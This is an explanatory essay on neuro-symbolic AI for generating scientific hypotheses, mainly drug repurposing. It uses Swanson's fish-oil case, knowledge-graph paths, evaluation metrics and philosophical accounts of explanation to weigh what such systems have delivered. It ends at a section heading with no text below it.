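# Neuro-symbolic AI and explainable hypothesis generation in science: what it has and has not delivered

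## Hypotheses, knowledge graphs and language models

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data as large arrays of numbers, with symbols that people can read, such as rules, equations and stores of facts. One of its uses is generating scientific hypotheses. Most published systems that do this work in drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, or in materials science. A typical system ranks existing drugs by how likely each is to help with a given disease, and shows the chain of recorded facts that links a high-ranked drug to the disease. The builders of these systems promise scientists a proposal with reasons they can inspect. The model for that promise is a piece of library research from 1986, which predates the systems themselves.

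### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed in 1986 that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers go into spasm in the cold. He inferred this from two sets of medical articles, without running an experiment. One set reported that fish oil, and in particular its component eicosapentaenoic acid, lowers the blood's viscosity (its resistance to flow), among other effects on the blood and blood vessels. The other reported abnormally high blood viscosity in Raynaud's patients. If high viscosity contributes to the disease, fish oil might help by thinning the blood.

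Nobody had drawn that inference in print. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two such literatures complementary, because together they imply something that neither contains, and noninteractive, because neither cites the other and other articles seldom or never cite them together. They label the pattern with letters: A (fish oil) affects B (blood viscosity), B bears on C (Raynaud's disease), so perhaps A affects C. They caution that joining the literatures draws attention to a connection that may be worth testing, but does not prove it.

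Swanson used the middle term, the blood changes, both to reach his hypothesis and to explain it. Without those changes, he had no reason to pair fish oil with Raynaud's disease rather than with some other illness. He could also point to them if a physician asked why fish oil should help, and anyone who doubted either link could look up the articles.

A double-blind clinical trial followed within two years. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil and timed how long a finger took to go into spasm in the cold. In their full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, the investigators could no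 longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to a journal of information science, took the first report of this trial as support for his method. The trial does support it, but more weakly than the story's later fame suggests. It was small, and its main results only just reached statistical significance. A later meta-analysis, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), covered 20 randomised trials in Raynaud's, three of them on essential fatty acids. It found no significant effect for any of the nutritional supplements and rated most of the trials as poor quality. The Albany trial measured spasm, blood pressure and blood flow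 in the finger, so it tested Swanson's hypothesis that fish oil helps but not his explanation that it works by thinning the blood.

One success also doesn't show how often such chains lead nowhere. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses that a handful of research groups had published in this tradition. Experiments later confirmed some of them. They describe the number of possible chains as astronomical, so the main problem is filtering them. They also point out that the further a hypothesis departs from what people already know, the more interesting it is but the less likely it is to be true. For example, if the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids probably do too, but a specialist could think of that without a computer.

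Swanson and Smalheiser's software, Arrowsmith, did only part of the filtering. It collected the titles of articles on A and on C, removed some 5,000 common words, and listed the remaining words that appeared in both sets. Someone who knew the subject then had to judge which shared words pointed to an argument. Automating more of that judgement requires findings in a form that a program can chain together, rather than a list of title words.

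### The same case as a graph

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which things are nodes and the relations between them are labelled links. The name spread after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012, and *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) traces several competing definitions since, some of which also demand a formal scheme of concepts and a program that draws inferences. The plain version is enough here. Each fact is a triple, written as subject, relation, object, and Swanson's two findings come out as:

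- (fish oil, lowers, blood viscosity)
- (blood viscosity, runs high in, Raynaud's disease)

The triples share a node, so they join into a path from fish oil to Raynaud's disease. Put the types of thing in place of the particular things and the path becomes a metapath, a pattern that many paths can fit: Substance–lowers–Bodily measure–runs high in–Disease. A rule goes one step further and attaches a conclusion to the pattern:

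may treat(X, D) ← lowers(X, M) ∧ runs high in(M, D)

The rule is that if X lowers a measure M, and M is high in disease D, then X may treat D. This can mislead, because M may be high either because it does the damage or because the body is compensating. For example, the heart races after heavy blood loss, so the rule would suggest a drug that slows the heart as a treatment for bleeding. One remedy is to attach a probability to each rule. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) gives an example of such a "soft" rule: if something is drivable and has four wheels, it is a car with probability 0.75.

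Two chains between the same pair of nodes can also suggest opposite effects. Swanson and Smalheiser studied the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease. Clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that the drug was protective, but they found an indirect connection by which it might worsen patients' cognitive problems. A reader can therefore infer from a path that a drug has some bearing on a disease, but whether the drug helps depends on what the links mean.

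Real graphs hold far more than two triples. In *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017) built Hetionet from 29 public sources, with 47,031 nodes of 11 types and 2,250,197 links of 24 types. Their standard example of a metapath is Compound–binds–Gene–associates–Disease, which picks out drugs that bind to the protein of a gene associated with the disease. They examined all 1,206 metapaths of two to four links that run from a compound to a disease. But a graph can yield only explanations made of the kinds of things its designers included, and none of Hetionet's node types is a bodily measurement such as blood viscosity, so Swanson's path has no natural place in it.

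With facts in this form, generating a hypothesis becomes link prediction, which means ranking the triples missing from the graph by how likely they are to be true. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* treats Swanson's search as this kind of problem. The fish oil hypothesis is the missing triple (fish oil, treats, Raynaud's disease), and the task is to rank it high among all the triples that pair a substance with that disease. Himmelstein and colleagues computed a probability of treatment for 209,168 compound-disease pairs. Sosa, Derry and colleagues (2020) did something similar for rare diseases in *A Literature-Based Knowledge Graph Embedding Method for Identifying Drug Repurposing Opportunities*, using a graph that language-processing software had extracted from the abstracts of some 28.6 million biomedical articles.

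Swanson needed the middle term to form his hypothesis, but it can be lost in this translation. A program that ranks missing triples only has to return a score, and whether it also returns a middle term depends on how it computes the score.

### How neural networks score a hypothesis

The most common way to score a missing triple is with an embedding, which gives each node and each relation a vector (a list of numbers). *Association Rules Enhanced Knowledge Graph Attention Network* (2020) illustrates this with TransE, a method from 2013. Training adjusts the numbers until the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's vector for recorded triples, and further away for false ones. The same calculation then scores triples that are not on record. Suppose fish oil has the vector (1, 3), "treats" has (2, −1) and Raynaud's disease has (3, 2). The first two vectors add up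 to exactly the third, so the triple gets the best possible score. A disease at (0, 5) is about 4.2 units away from that sum, so it ranks lower.

Sosa and colleagues multiply the drug's and the disease's vectors entry by entry, whereas TransE adds vectors. They then weight the products by the vector for "treatment" and sum them. Each vector has 128 entries, which training fits to hundreds of thousands of triples at once, and an entry need not correspond to a named property such as viscosity.

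A graph neural network starts with a vector for each node and recomputes it from the vectors of the node's neighbours, using weights learned in training. The first round mixes in the direct neighbours, and the second mixes in their neighbours. After two rounds, the vector for fish oil blends contributions from blood viscosity, Raynaud's disease and everything else nearby. Swanson's path affects the output, but the output is a number, and nobody can simply read the path back from it.

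A language model is trained on a very large body of text until it predicts well how a passage continues, and it answers a question by producing a continuation piece by piece. Asked for a treatment for Raynaud's disease, it will propose one and, on request, give a paragraph of reasons that may read very much like Swanson's. But it produces the reasons in the same way as the proposal, and nothing guarantees that those reasons led it to propose the drug.

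DeLong and colleagues object that no human can follow the individual steps these networks take to reach an output, because the networks have many layers and up to billions of parameters.

An error in Sosa and colleagues' results illustrates this problem. Their 30 highest-scoring proposals included acetazolamide, a glaucoma drug, for the nerve disease ALS, a pairing they classed as possibly harmful. They could not tell from the score what had gone wrong, so they listed every short path between the drug and the disease in the graph and ranked the paths by the strength of their weakest link. The best path ran from acetazolamide to glaucoma to the gene OPTN to ALS, because the drug treats glaucoma and mutations in OPTN can cause both diseases. The inference fails because acetazolamide does not act on OPTN, which a pharmacologist could recognize immediately from the path. But Sosa and colleagues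 found this path through a separate search after the prediction, so it may not be what produced the score. They suggest that graphs would support better hypotheses if they recorded more specific effects, such as a drug raising blood pressure, which is the kind of link Swanson's case depended on.

### Joining networks and symbols

Opacity is one of two complaints behind the hybrid systems. *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work with language models, says that hypothesis generators often function as "black boxes" and recommends logic-based reasoning as one way to earn researchers' trust. The other complaint is that language models can state invented facts as fluently as real ones, including mechanisms that no experiment has found and articles that nobody wrote. Such inventions are especially hard to catch in a hypothesis,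 because readers expect it to contain something unfamiliar.

Builders of graph systems present the graph as the answer to both. Sony AI (2026), whose researchers predict links from the history of the scientific literature, contrasts its graphs with language models, which "often lack clear reasoning paths". One of its researchers, Pablo Sánchez Martín, says the team knows exactly where each predicted connection comes from because it is grounded in the literature. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* similarly argues that a chain from drug to target to pathway to disease is easier to interpret than a score alone. Sánchez Martín's claim needs some qualification, because the literature does not yet contain the predicted connection, only the links around it. Those links can also be wrong. DeLong and colleagues note that graphs contain false facts as well as gaps, and that a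 missing link may mean either that the connection is false or that nobody has recorded it.

DeLong and colleagues define neuro-symbolic AI as combining deep learning with symbolic reasoning. They list six ways to combine them, based on a scheme by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. His first category, in which a network takes symbols as input and produces symbols as output, would include any language model, since words are symbols. The term is more useful for systems in which a neural network and some explicit structure (a graph, rules, equations or proofs) both help produce or check the output. That definition excludes Himmelstein and colleagues' predictor, which feeds its metapaths into a logistic regression, a statistical model with no neural network. Most systems for generating hypotheses use one of three arrangements.

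In the tightest arrangement, symbols guide the network. Rules can supply extra training examples or fix the network's structure, or the graph can restrict the network so that it reaches a disease only by following recorded links. In another arrangement, the network proposes hypotheses and a symbolic system checks them. The value of the check depends on the checker. A program that verifies mathematical proofs can determine whether a proof is valid, whereas a graph can confirm only that the individual links of an argument are on record and cannot test the new link itself. In the loosest arrangement, a program retrieves relevant triples from the graph, writes them out as sentences and adds them to the language model's input. This gives the model real facts to work from, but it may not use them.

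### How researchers score the rankings

Researchers test link prediction by hiding some of the true triples, having the system rank the candidates, and checking how high the hidden ones rank. To illustrate the usual scores, suppose a system ranks ten drugs for one disease, and the three that really treat it come 1st, 4th and 10th.

Hits@k is the share of true drugs that land in the first k places. Here Hits@3 is one third and Hits@5 is two thirds. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by each true drug's place, which here is (1 + 1/4 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.45. Places near the top affect it most. Many papers filter the list before working out each true drug's place, removing the other true drugs above it so that one right answer doesn't count against another. Places 1, 4 and 10 then become 1, 3 and 8. Although the ranking is the same, mean reciprocal rank rises to 0.49 and Hits@3 doubles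 to two thirds.

The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the whole list. Precision is the share of true drugs among those read so far, and recall is the share of all true drugs found so far. Precision is 1/1 at the first true drug, 2/4 at the next and 3/10 at the last. Averaging these three values, the usual way to compute the area, gives 0.60.

Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen true drug ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Three true drugs and seven wrong ones make 21 pairs, and the true drug ranks higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.57. Adding 990 more wrong drugs at the bottom of the list raises the AUROC to 0.997, although the other scores stay the same and a scientist reading from the top would notice no difference.

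Real lists resemble the longer one. Hetionet records 755 treatments among the 209,168 pairs that Himmelstein and colleagues scored, so a random ordering would have a precision of about 0.4%. Sosa and colleagues tested their model on 355 known treatments and 355 random pairs, where a random ordering would have a precision of 50%. Their AUROC of 0.89 shows that the model separates known treatments from random pairs, but it gives little idea of how many false leads a pharmacologist would find near the top of a full list. That number is hard to know in any case, because these tests usually count every unrecorded pair as wrong, as they would have done in 1986 with fish oil for Raynaud's disease.

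## What an explanation of a hypothesis can be, and whether science needs one

Swanson's argument recorded how he had reached his hypothesis, cited published articles as evidence, and described what fish oil might do in the body. When a machine proposes a hypothesis, it can provide one of these without the others, and researchers call any one of them an explanation. Bajorath (2025), in *From scientific theory to duality of predictive artificial intelligence models*, observes that studies of explainable AI often fail to distinguish the explanation of a model from its interpretation and from causality.

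### Five things people call an explanation

A trace, the record of the steps by which a system reached its hypothesis, can be complete and still be of no use to a scientist. When TransE scores fish oil for Raynaud's disease, the trace is a sum of vectors, which anyone can check without learning anything about blood. The philosopher Eamon Duede makes the same point about neural networks in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022). They are fully transparent mathematically, because every weight is open to inspection, but in general nobody can translate the weights into terms that describe what is being studied.

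Provenance is the set of sources that the links or statements come from. Sosa and colleagues' path from acetazolamide to ALS had provenance because the literature supports each link. But the path was not a trace, since it came from a separate search, and it gave no account of how the drug could help.

A mechanism is the chain of causes in the world that would make the hypothesis true. People can benefit from one for a long time without knowing what it is. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) uses the history of scurvy to show the harm this ignorance can do. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure the disease, and from 1797 the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration. The remedy still failed on and off for more than a century. Suppliers boiled the juice, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, and nobody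 knew that any of this mattered. The failures made sense once chemists had identified vitamin C in the 1930s. Lind had good evidence for his remedy but no mechanism, and the mechanism, once found, did not explain how he had thought of lemons.

A derivation is an argument from stated premises to the thing that needs explaining. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made this the definition of scientific explanation in 1948, in what philosophers call the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means based on laws). Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DN-Hypo-Pipeline*, set it out like this:

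- L₁, …, Lᵣ: general laws
- C₁, …, Cₖ: conditions that hold in the particular case
- E: the phenomenon, which must follow logically from the laws and conditions together

The premises must be true and include at least one law without which the argument fails. Applying a rule to triples has much the same form, so symbolic systems can readily produce derivations. But a derivation need not mention a cause. Suppose a storm follows whenever the barometer falls sharply, and it has just done so. We can deduce that a storm is coming, but the barometer does not cause it. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm.

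Lin and colleagues accept that this makes Hempel's model too permissive, so they add the philosopher Wesley Salmon's condition that an explanation may draw only on causal processes at work in the phenomenon. In their system, a language model describes how the phenomenon comes about, identifies the general properties involved, retrieves laws that relate them, and builds a derivation from those laws. Human experts and language models rated the resulting hypotheses well above those from direct prompting. However, the hypotheses concerned data-science methods, where a researcher can turn an idea into an algorithm and run it. Pharmacology has few generalisations that hold without exception, and a rule that holds three times in four makes its conclusion likely without entailing it.

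The fifth kind of explanation is a rationale, a justification that a language model writes in prose. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that someone who asks "why?" may want a cause or reasons that justify a decision. A rationale offers reasons. A language model might give excellent reasons for trying fish oil when its answer was actually determined by how often the two names appeared together in its training text. It might also give reasons that can't be traced to any source.

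Much of the confusion comes from mixing up explanations of the system with explanations of the world. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, adopt two terms from Srećković and colleagues. A process explanation, such as a trace, accounts for a model's prediction, and a phenomenon explanation, such as a mechanism, accounts for what the model makes predictions about. Philosophers disagree even about whether the classic theories of explanation apply to the network itself. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects a proposal that Hempel's account and three others apply to deep neural networks as they would to any natural phenomenon.

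### Vincristine and blood cancer

A published example shows how far a well-documented path can be from a mechanism. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, describe REx, a program that learns to walk through a graph from a drug to a disease, link by link. One of their showpieces is the hypothesis that the drug vincristine treats hematologic cancer, meaning cancer of the blood. Doctors have used vincristine against leukaemia since the 1960s, so the interest lies in the explanation and not in the proposal. One strand of it runs through a side effect:

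vincristine –causes→ nerve damage ←causes– vinblastine –treats→ blood cancer

Nunes and colleagues checked the literature and found that the two drugs belong to the same chemical family, the vinca alkaloids, and that both can damage nerves, which can cause hearing loss.

The path does not show how vincristine acts on the cancer. The drug binds to tubulin, the protein from which cells build the fibres that pull their chromosomes apart, so cancer cells die when they try to divide. Nerve cells use fibres of the same protein to carry material along their length, which is a large part of why the drug harms them. The benefit and the side effect both result from this binding, just as a storm and a falling barometer both result from a drop in air pressure.

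That does not make the path worthless. Drugs that act on the same target often share side effects, so a shared side effect is a clue. To turn the clue into a derivation, someone would have to adopt a rule such as:

may treat(X, D) ← causes(X, S) ∧ causes(Y, S) ∧ treats(Y, D)

Here S is a side effect that drugs X and Y share, and Y already treats the disease D. The antibiotic gentamicin can also cause hearing loss, so when S is hearing loss, the rule gives gentamicin as a treatment for blood cancer. The vincristine case is not isolated, since Nunes and colleagues report that REx clearly favours side-effect paths on Hetionet.

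A second strand of the explanation goes from vincristine to cancer of the lymphatic system, which it treats, then to the gene TIA1, which researchers have associated with that cancer, and from there to blood cancer. Nunes and colleagues present this as an example of a graph identifying a causal mechanism, and add that TIA1 helps regulate processes that matter to the survival of cancer cells, including programmed cell death. But no link shows vincristine acting on TIA1. The acetazolamide path followed the same pattern, in which a drug treats one disease and that disease shares a gene with another. A reader who saw only the two paths could not tell that the acetazolamide pairing might do harm while the vincristine pairing is a standard treatment.

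Whether the path is a trace depends on where the hypothesis came from. Nunes and colleagues also propose applying REx to hypotheses from other methods, and in those cases the path played no part in producing the hypothesis. Their fidelity measure can't show whether a path is a trace, because it is 1 if the path reaches the disease and 0 if it doesn't. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the system's output, is a stronger property than fidelity. REx also doesn't write a rationale, so the persuasive sentences about cell survival are the researchers' own.

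Nunes and colleagues cite the philosopher Juan Durán for the view that AI must be able to generate scientific explanations if it is to serve science. In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), he says that such an explanation needs three parts: the thing to explain, the material that explains it, and an explanatory relation between them. The vincristine path has the first two, but in place of the third it has a connection, which doesn't show that one depends on the other.

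Durán also objects that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. An example from Nunes and colleagues fits this complaint: sunitinib is an antineoplastic (anti-cancer) agent, such agents treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. They call this explanation correct and causal but not scientifically relevant. Even "causal" seems too strong, because the explanation only sorts a drug and a disease into classes. They prefer an explanation in which sunitinib inhibits a kind of enzyme activity that a patient's mutation affects, which names something the drug might do.

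### The argument for explained hypotheses

The full case for neuro-symbolic systems, as a way to produce hypotheses that are worth more to science because they come with reasons, needs five premises:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. Its links are true.
3. It gives a mechanism.
4. It helps experts judge the hypothesis.
5. Hypotheses chosen with its help succeed more often in experiments.

Researchers can test faithfulness by removing the links that the explanation cites and checking whether the hypothesis drops further in the ranking than it does when they remove other links. Boge and Mosig describe a similar test in particle physics, where researchers statistically removed a physical quantity from the training data. The network's performance collapsed, which is good evidence that it had been relying on that quantity. A pharmacologist doesn't need faithfulness, because a path that describes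 a real mechanism is just as valuable whether or not it produced the score. But if an explanation isn't faithful, the system's record of good predictions gives no reason to trust it, because the predictions and the explanation have separate origins.

Checking whether the links are true requires sampling them, reading the sources and sometimes repeating the experiments. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each of four links has a 90% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. Even a chain of true links can still end in a false conclusion, as the gentamicin example shows. An opponent would rather spend the effort testing the conclusion directly.

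Only an intervention can show that an explanation has found a mechanism. If vincristine works by binding tubulin, cancer cells with an altered tubulin that the drug cannot bind should survive it. Hazra and Anandaram (2026), in *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, conclude that links in a graph such as Hetionet remain associations, and that explaining a predicted treatment by a path does not establish that the drug works. For systems that look for drugs whose targets lie close to disease proteins in a network, Hazra and Anandaram ask for evidence that the drug shifts the target in the right direction, in the relevant disease, at a dose patients can reach; a prediction explained by a path needs the same evidence.

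Plausible paths may also be too easy to find. Boge and Mosig compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin found in evolutionary biology, where someone could invent a use for any trait with enough effort. REx finds an average of 12 relevant paths per hypothesis in Hetionet, which Nunes and colleagues take as a sign of how complex drug repurposing is. It would be more informative to know how many equally good paths REx can find from a drug to diseases the drug does not treat.

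The right way to test whether explanations help experts is to give specialists a mixture of true and false hypotheses, some with explanations and some without, and count their mistakes. Nunes and colleagues instead asked two life-science graduates to rate the quality of ten REx explanations, each alongside one from an older program. The graduates preferred the REx explanation every time, but people can also be satisfied with the explanation of a false hypothesis. Preferring explanations can even lead to worse decisions. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* describes a conference audience in which all but one person chose a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death over a robot with a 2% risk, on the understanding that nobody knew how the robot worked or could question it.

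Testing the last premise requires a direct comparison. A laboratory would draw up one list of candidates by score alone and another by score and explanation, test both on the same budget without telling the experimenters which was which, and compare the results. Single successes cannot replace this comparison, whether or not they came with an explanation. A graph-based search put forward baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID-19 and gave an explanation. A deep-learning model picked out halicin as a possible antibiotic with little indication of how it might work, and laboratory tests then showed that it acts against several pathogens and cures infections in mice. Even if explained hypotheses succeeded more often, the explanations might not be the reason. Well-studied drugs have more links in a graph and so more paths, and they may do better simply because people know more about them.

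### Duede's argument that later tests are enough

Duede's objection makes most of these premises unnecessary. He starts from Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream, the experiments that confirm it are no weaker. Duede argues that a network's opacity does harm when people treat its output as a finding, as he thinks they do with predicted protein structures, but not when the output only directs their attention to something they then establish by other means.

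His best case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between certain geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would have given 25%. They then measured which inputs mattered most to its accuracy, and three stood out. From these three they built a quantity they called the natural slope and conjectured how it relates to the signature. Computer searches turned up knots that broke the conjecture, so they revised it and proved the revised version:

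|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature of the knot K, vol and inj are two other geometric quantities, and c is a constant. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature, and its proof does not depend on the network.

Duede's other case is the prediction of where aftershocks occur. The best existing theory had an AUROC of 0.583, not much better than guessing, while a neural network reached 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress in the rock, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Nobody had previously thought these quantities relevant. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified by physical principles and its own predictive success, and that no one needs to know whether or how the network represents stress.

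Durán and Nico Formanek reach a similar conclusion from a different direction. They hold that a person may justifiably believe a computer model's output without seeing inside the model if the model is reliable, and that its reliability can rest on validation, robustness checks, past performance and expert knowledge. Durán therefore wants explanations from scientific AI but thinks people can decide whether to believe its output without transparency. These positions are compatible because understanding a disease and trusting a prediction about it are different aims. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) repeats Duede's division for today's AI scientists, arguing that opaque models can be very productive in discovery but a severe liability in justification.

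Duede is right that an opaque origin does not count against a hypothesis that has passed good tests. But his division leaves open how to decide which untested ideas deserve a test. Some philosophers treat this as a separate stage called pursuit. Duede mentions the idea in a footnote, and holds that a network's predictive accuracy is sufficient to guide pursuit. Explained hypotheses have to show their advantage at this stage, and the knot case supports his opponents. The mathematicians used an explanation of sorts when they measured which inputs mattered. Duede replies that this only saved computing time, since they could have tried combinations of inputs one after another. In drug repurposing, however, trying the alternatives one after another means running experiments on them.

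Accuracy can also be a poor guide to unfamiliar cases, and new hypotheses are unfamiliar by definition. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of a climate model. It was highly accurate in tests but failed once the sea surface warmed by more than four degrees, because those conditions were outside its training data. A model that ranks known treatments well might fail in the same way on the most valuable proposals.

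### Choosing which tests to run

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that selecting hypotheses matters as much as generating them, because many generated hypotheses are worthless. It recommends checking, among other things, whether a hypothesis is mechanistically plausible and whether a decisive test is available at a proportionate cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that two of a system's top 100 candidates work and a laboratory can test 20. If it chooses at random, it can expect 0.4 successes. If reading the explanations lets a pharmacologist discard half of the bad candidates and none of the good ones, 51 remain and the expected number of successes nearly doubles, to 0.78. If the pharmacologist also discards one of the two good candidates, the expected number falls back to 0.4. Explanations therefore improve the selection only if they lead the pharmacologist to reject a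 larger share of the bad candidates than of the good ones, and only the comparison of success rates can show whether they do.

An explanation can also suggest which experiment to do. Bertl and Sinno, in *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, imagine a system that proposes a drug for fibrosis (scarring of tissue) based on a chain with one poorly supported link, an interaction between two proteins. Researchers could test that interaction cheaply before spending money on animals. With only a score, they would not know where to start. Real cases with the same structure are easy to find. Swanson's explanation, for example, suggested a test that the Albany trial left out, measuring blood viscosity in patients who took fish oil.

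Boge and Mosig give a way to say how useful such a test is. They borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E, given what people already know:

(P(H | E) − P(H | not E)) / (P(H | E) + P(H | not E))

The measure runs from −1 to 1. In a hypothetical example, vincristine must work through either tubulin or TIA1, and both are equally likely at the outset. Researchers expose cells whose tubulin the drug cannot bind. The cells have a 90% chance of surviving if the drug works through tubulin and a 10% chance if it works through TIA1. Survival then raises the probability of the tubulin hypothesis to 0.9 and death lowers it to 0.1, so the measure is 0.8. An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses scores 0, even if it fits the favoured one well. Boge and Mosig want researchers to test every explanation they draw from an AI system in cases where rival explanations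 predict a different result.

An explanation can suggest a good experiment even if it is unfaithful, that is, even if the path it gives had no effect on the model's score. *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that explanations produced after a prediction can serve as starting points for research into possible causes. The path must still be specific enough to be wrong. "Sunitinib is an anti-cancer agent", for example, suggests no experiment.

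Discovery and justification are also harder to separate when one system both proposes a hypothesis and weighs the evidence for it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) introduces a method that turns such an agent's reasoning into a graph of operations and looks for failures such as ignored evidence and unresolved contradictions. If nobody else has weighed the evidence, the trace of the agent's reasoning is part of the justification for its conclusion, so Duede's own standard would require someone to inspect it.

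### What regulators ask for

Defenders of explainable systems also appeal to regulation. On 14 January 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released ten *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. The principles cover AI used to generate or analyse evidence, from early research to safety monitoring (EMA, 2026). The law firm McGuireWoods, in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, notes that they are not formal guidance for industry but signal future guidance.

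Three of the ten principles concern explanation. Under the sixth, developers document their data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them. Under the seventh, they consider interpretability and explainability along with predictive performance when designing a model. Under the tenth, they give users plain information about a system, including its limitations and its interpretability or explainability. In the terms used above, the agencies want provenance and a record of how people handled the data, but none of the ten principles requires a mechanism.

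Bertl and Sinno write that repurposing predictions without a mechanistic justification fail the agencies' requirements "by design", which goes further than the text. Under the second principle, the amount of validation and oversight depends on the use and the risk, so a system that only suggests what to test next should face lighter demands than one whose output supports an application for approval. According to the same document, agencies authorise drugs on demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety. A drug suggested by an opaque model could meet that standard if it did well in ordinary trials, as Duede would expect. The appeal to regulation is therefore a much stronger argument for good record-keeping than for mechanistic explanation.

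### The MURP proposal

Bertl and Sinno's own proposal is more careful than their reading of the regulators. They want a repurposing system to return an evidence chain with each hypothesis, normally running from drug to target to pathway to phenotype (an observable trait) to clinical outcome. They would assess each hypothesis h on four dimensions, whose initials give the name MURP:

MURPₕ = ⟨Mₕ, Uₕ, Rₕ, Pₕ⟩

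M is mechanistic coherence. Experts check that the chain runs in the right biological direction and through tissues that matter to the disease. U is uncertainty, which the system should report for each link as well as for the prediction, to show where a chain is weakest. R is robustness, which means whether the same chain survives when someone removes poorly supported links, retrains the model or uses another version of the graph. P is provenance, which for each link includes the database, the type of evidence and whether a curator has checked it.

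Bertl and Sinno do not combine the four into one score, because their importance depends on the use. In early exploration a strong statistical signal may be enough, and they accept halicin as proof that a valuable discovery can begin without a known mechanism. They expect more of an explanation when the decision based on it is more expensive or dangerous.

The vincristine path would do well on provenance and badly on mechanistic coherence, since it contains no target. That is useful to know, and REx's own measure of fidelity cannot show it. But judging new hypotheses by their coherence with known biology counts against ideas that are right for reasons nobody has yet discovered, as well as removing nonsense. Bertl and Sinno report no trial of their standard and call for prospective studies of whether it improves experimental hit rates over choosing by accuracy.

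MURP also leaves out faithfulness. The robustness check comes closest to testing it. But a program that searches for paths after the prediction could return the same sensible chain from every version of the graph, even if the score came from something else, such as the number of links the drug has.

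## Predictions made by following paths and rules

Some systems can propose a disease for a drug only by reaching it link by link, so the path they display as an explanation is the one they followed to make the prediction. This design seems to secure faithfulness, the first of the five premises, but an audit of one such system, MARS, showed that it guarantees less than it appears to.

### Counting paths and mining rules

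Himmelstein and colleagues took the most direct approach in Project Rephetio, the study for which they built Hetionet. For each drug and disease, they counted the paths of each metapath between them. A raw count mostly favors nodes with many links, so they gave less weight to paths whose nodes had higher degrees (numbers of links). Each degree is usually raised to the power −0.4, so a degree of 1 leaves the path's weight unchanged and a degree of 100 multiplies it by 0.16. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights* shows the next step, a table with a row for each drug-disease pair and a column for each metapath. A logistic regression fitted to this table estimates how much each kind of connection raises the probability of treatment. Of the 1,206 metapaths, 27 were useful enough to include as columns.

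A rule miner finds its own patterns. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe AnyBURL, which starts from a triple already in the graph, such as (Ed, speaks, Dutch). It walks at random until it finds another route between the same two nodes: Ed lives in the Netherlands, where the official language is Dutch. Then it replaces the names with variables:

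speaks(X, Y) ← lives in(X, A) ∧ has official language(A, Y)

The rule's confidence is the share of cases matching the right-hand side for which the graph also records the left-hand side. If 100 person-language pairs match, and the graph records that the person speaks the language in 80 of them, the confidence is 0.8. AnyBURL gives each candidate answer the confidence of the best rule that supports it, so that rule alone determines the score. AnyBURL contains no neural network, which makes it a useful baseline for systems that do.

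A readable rule can still have a misleading confidence. For example, one rule holds that X is married to Y if X and B have the same son and B is the spouse of Y. If the program lets X and B be the same person, the rule reduces to the fact that people are married to their spouses, and it looks far better than it is. Meilicke and colleagues required different variables to stand for different nodes. On a graph of English word meanings, this cut the number of strong rules from 2,004 to 215, and the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first rose from 0.739 to 0.938.

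### An agent that learns to walk

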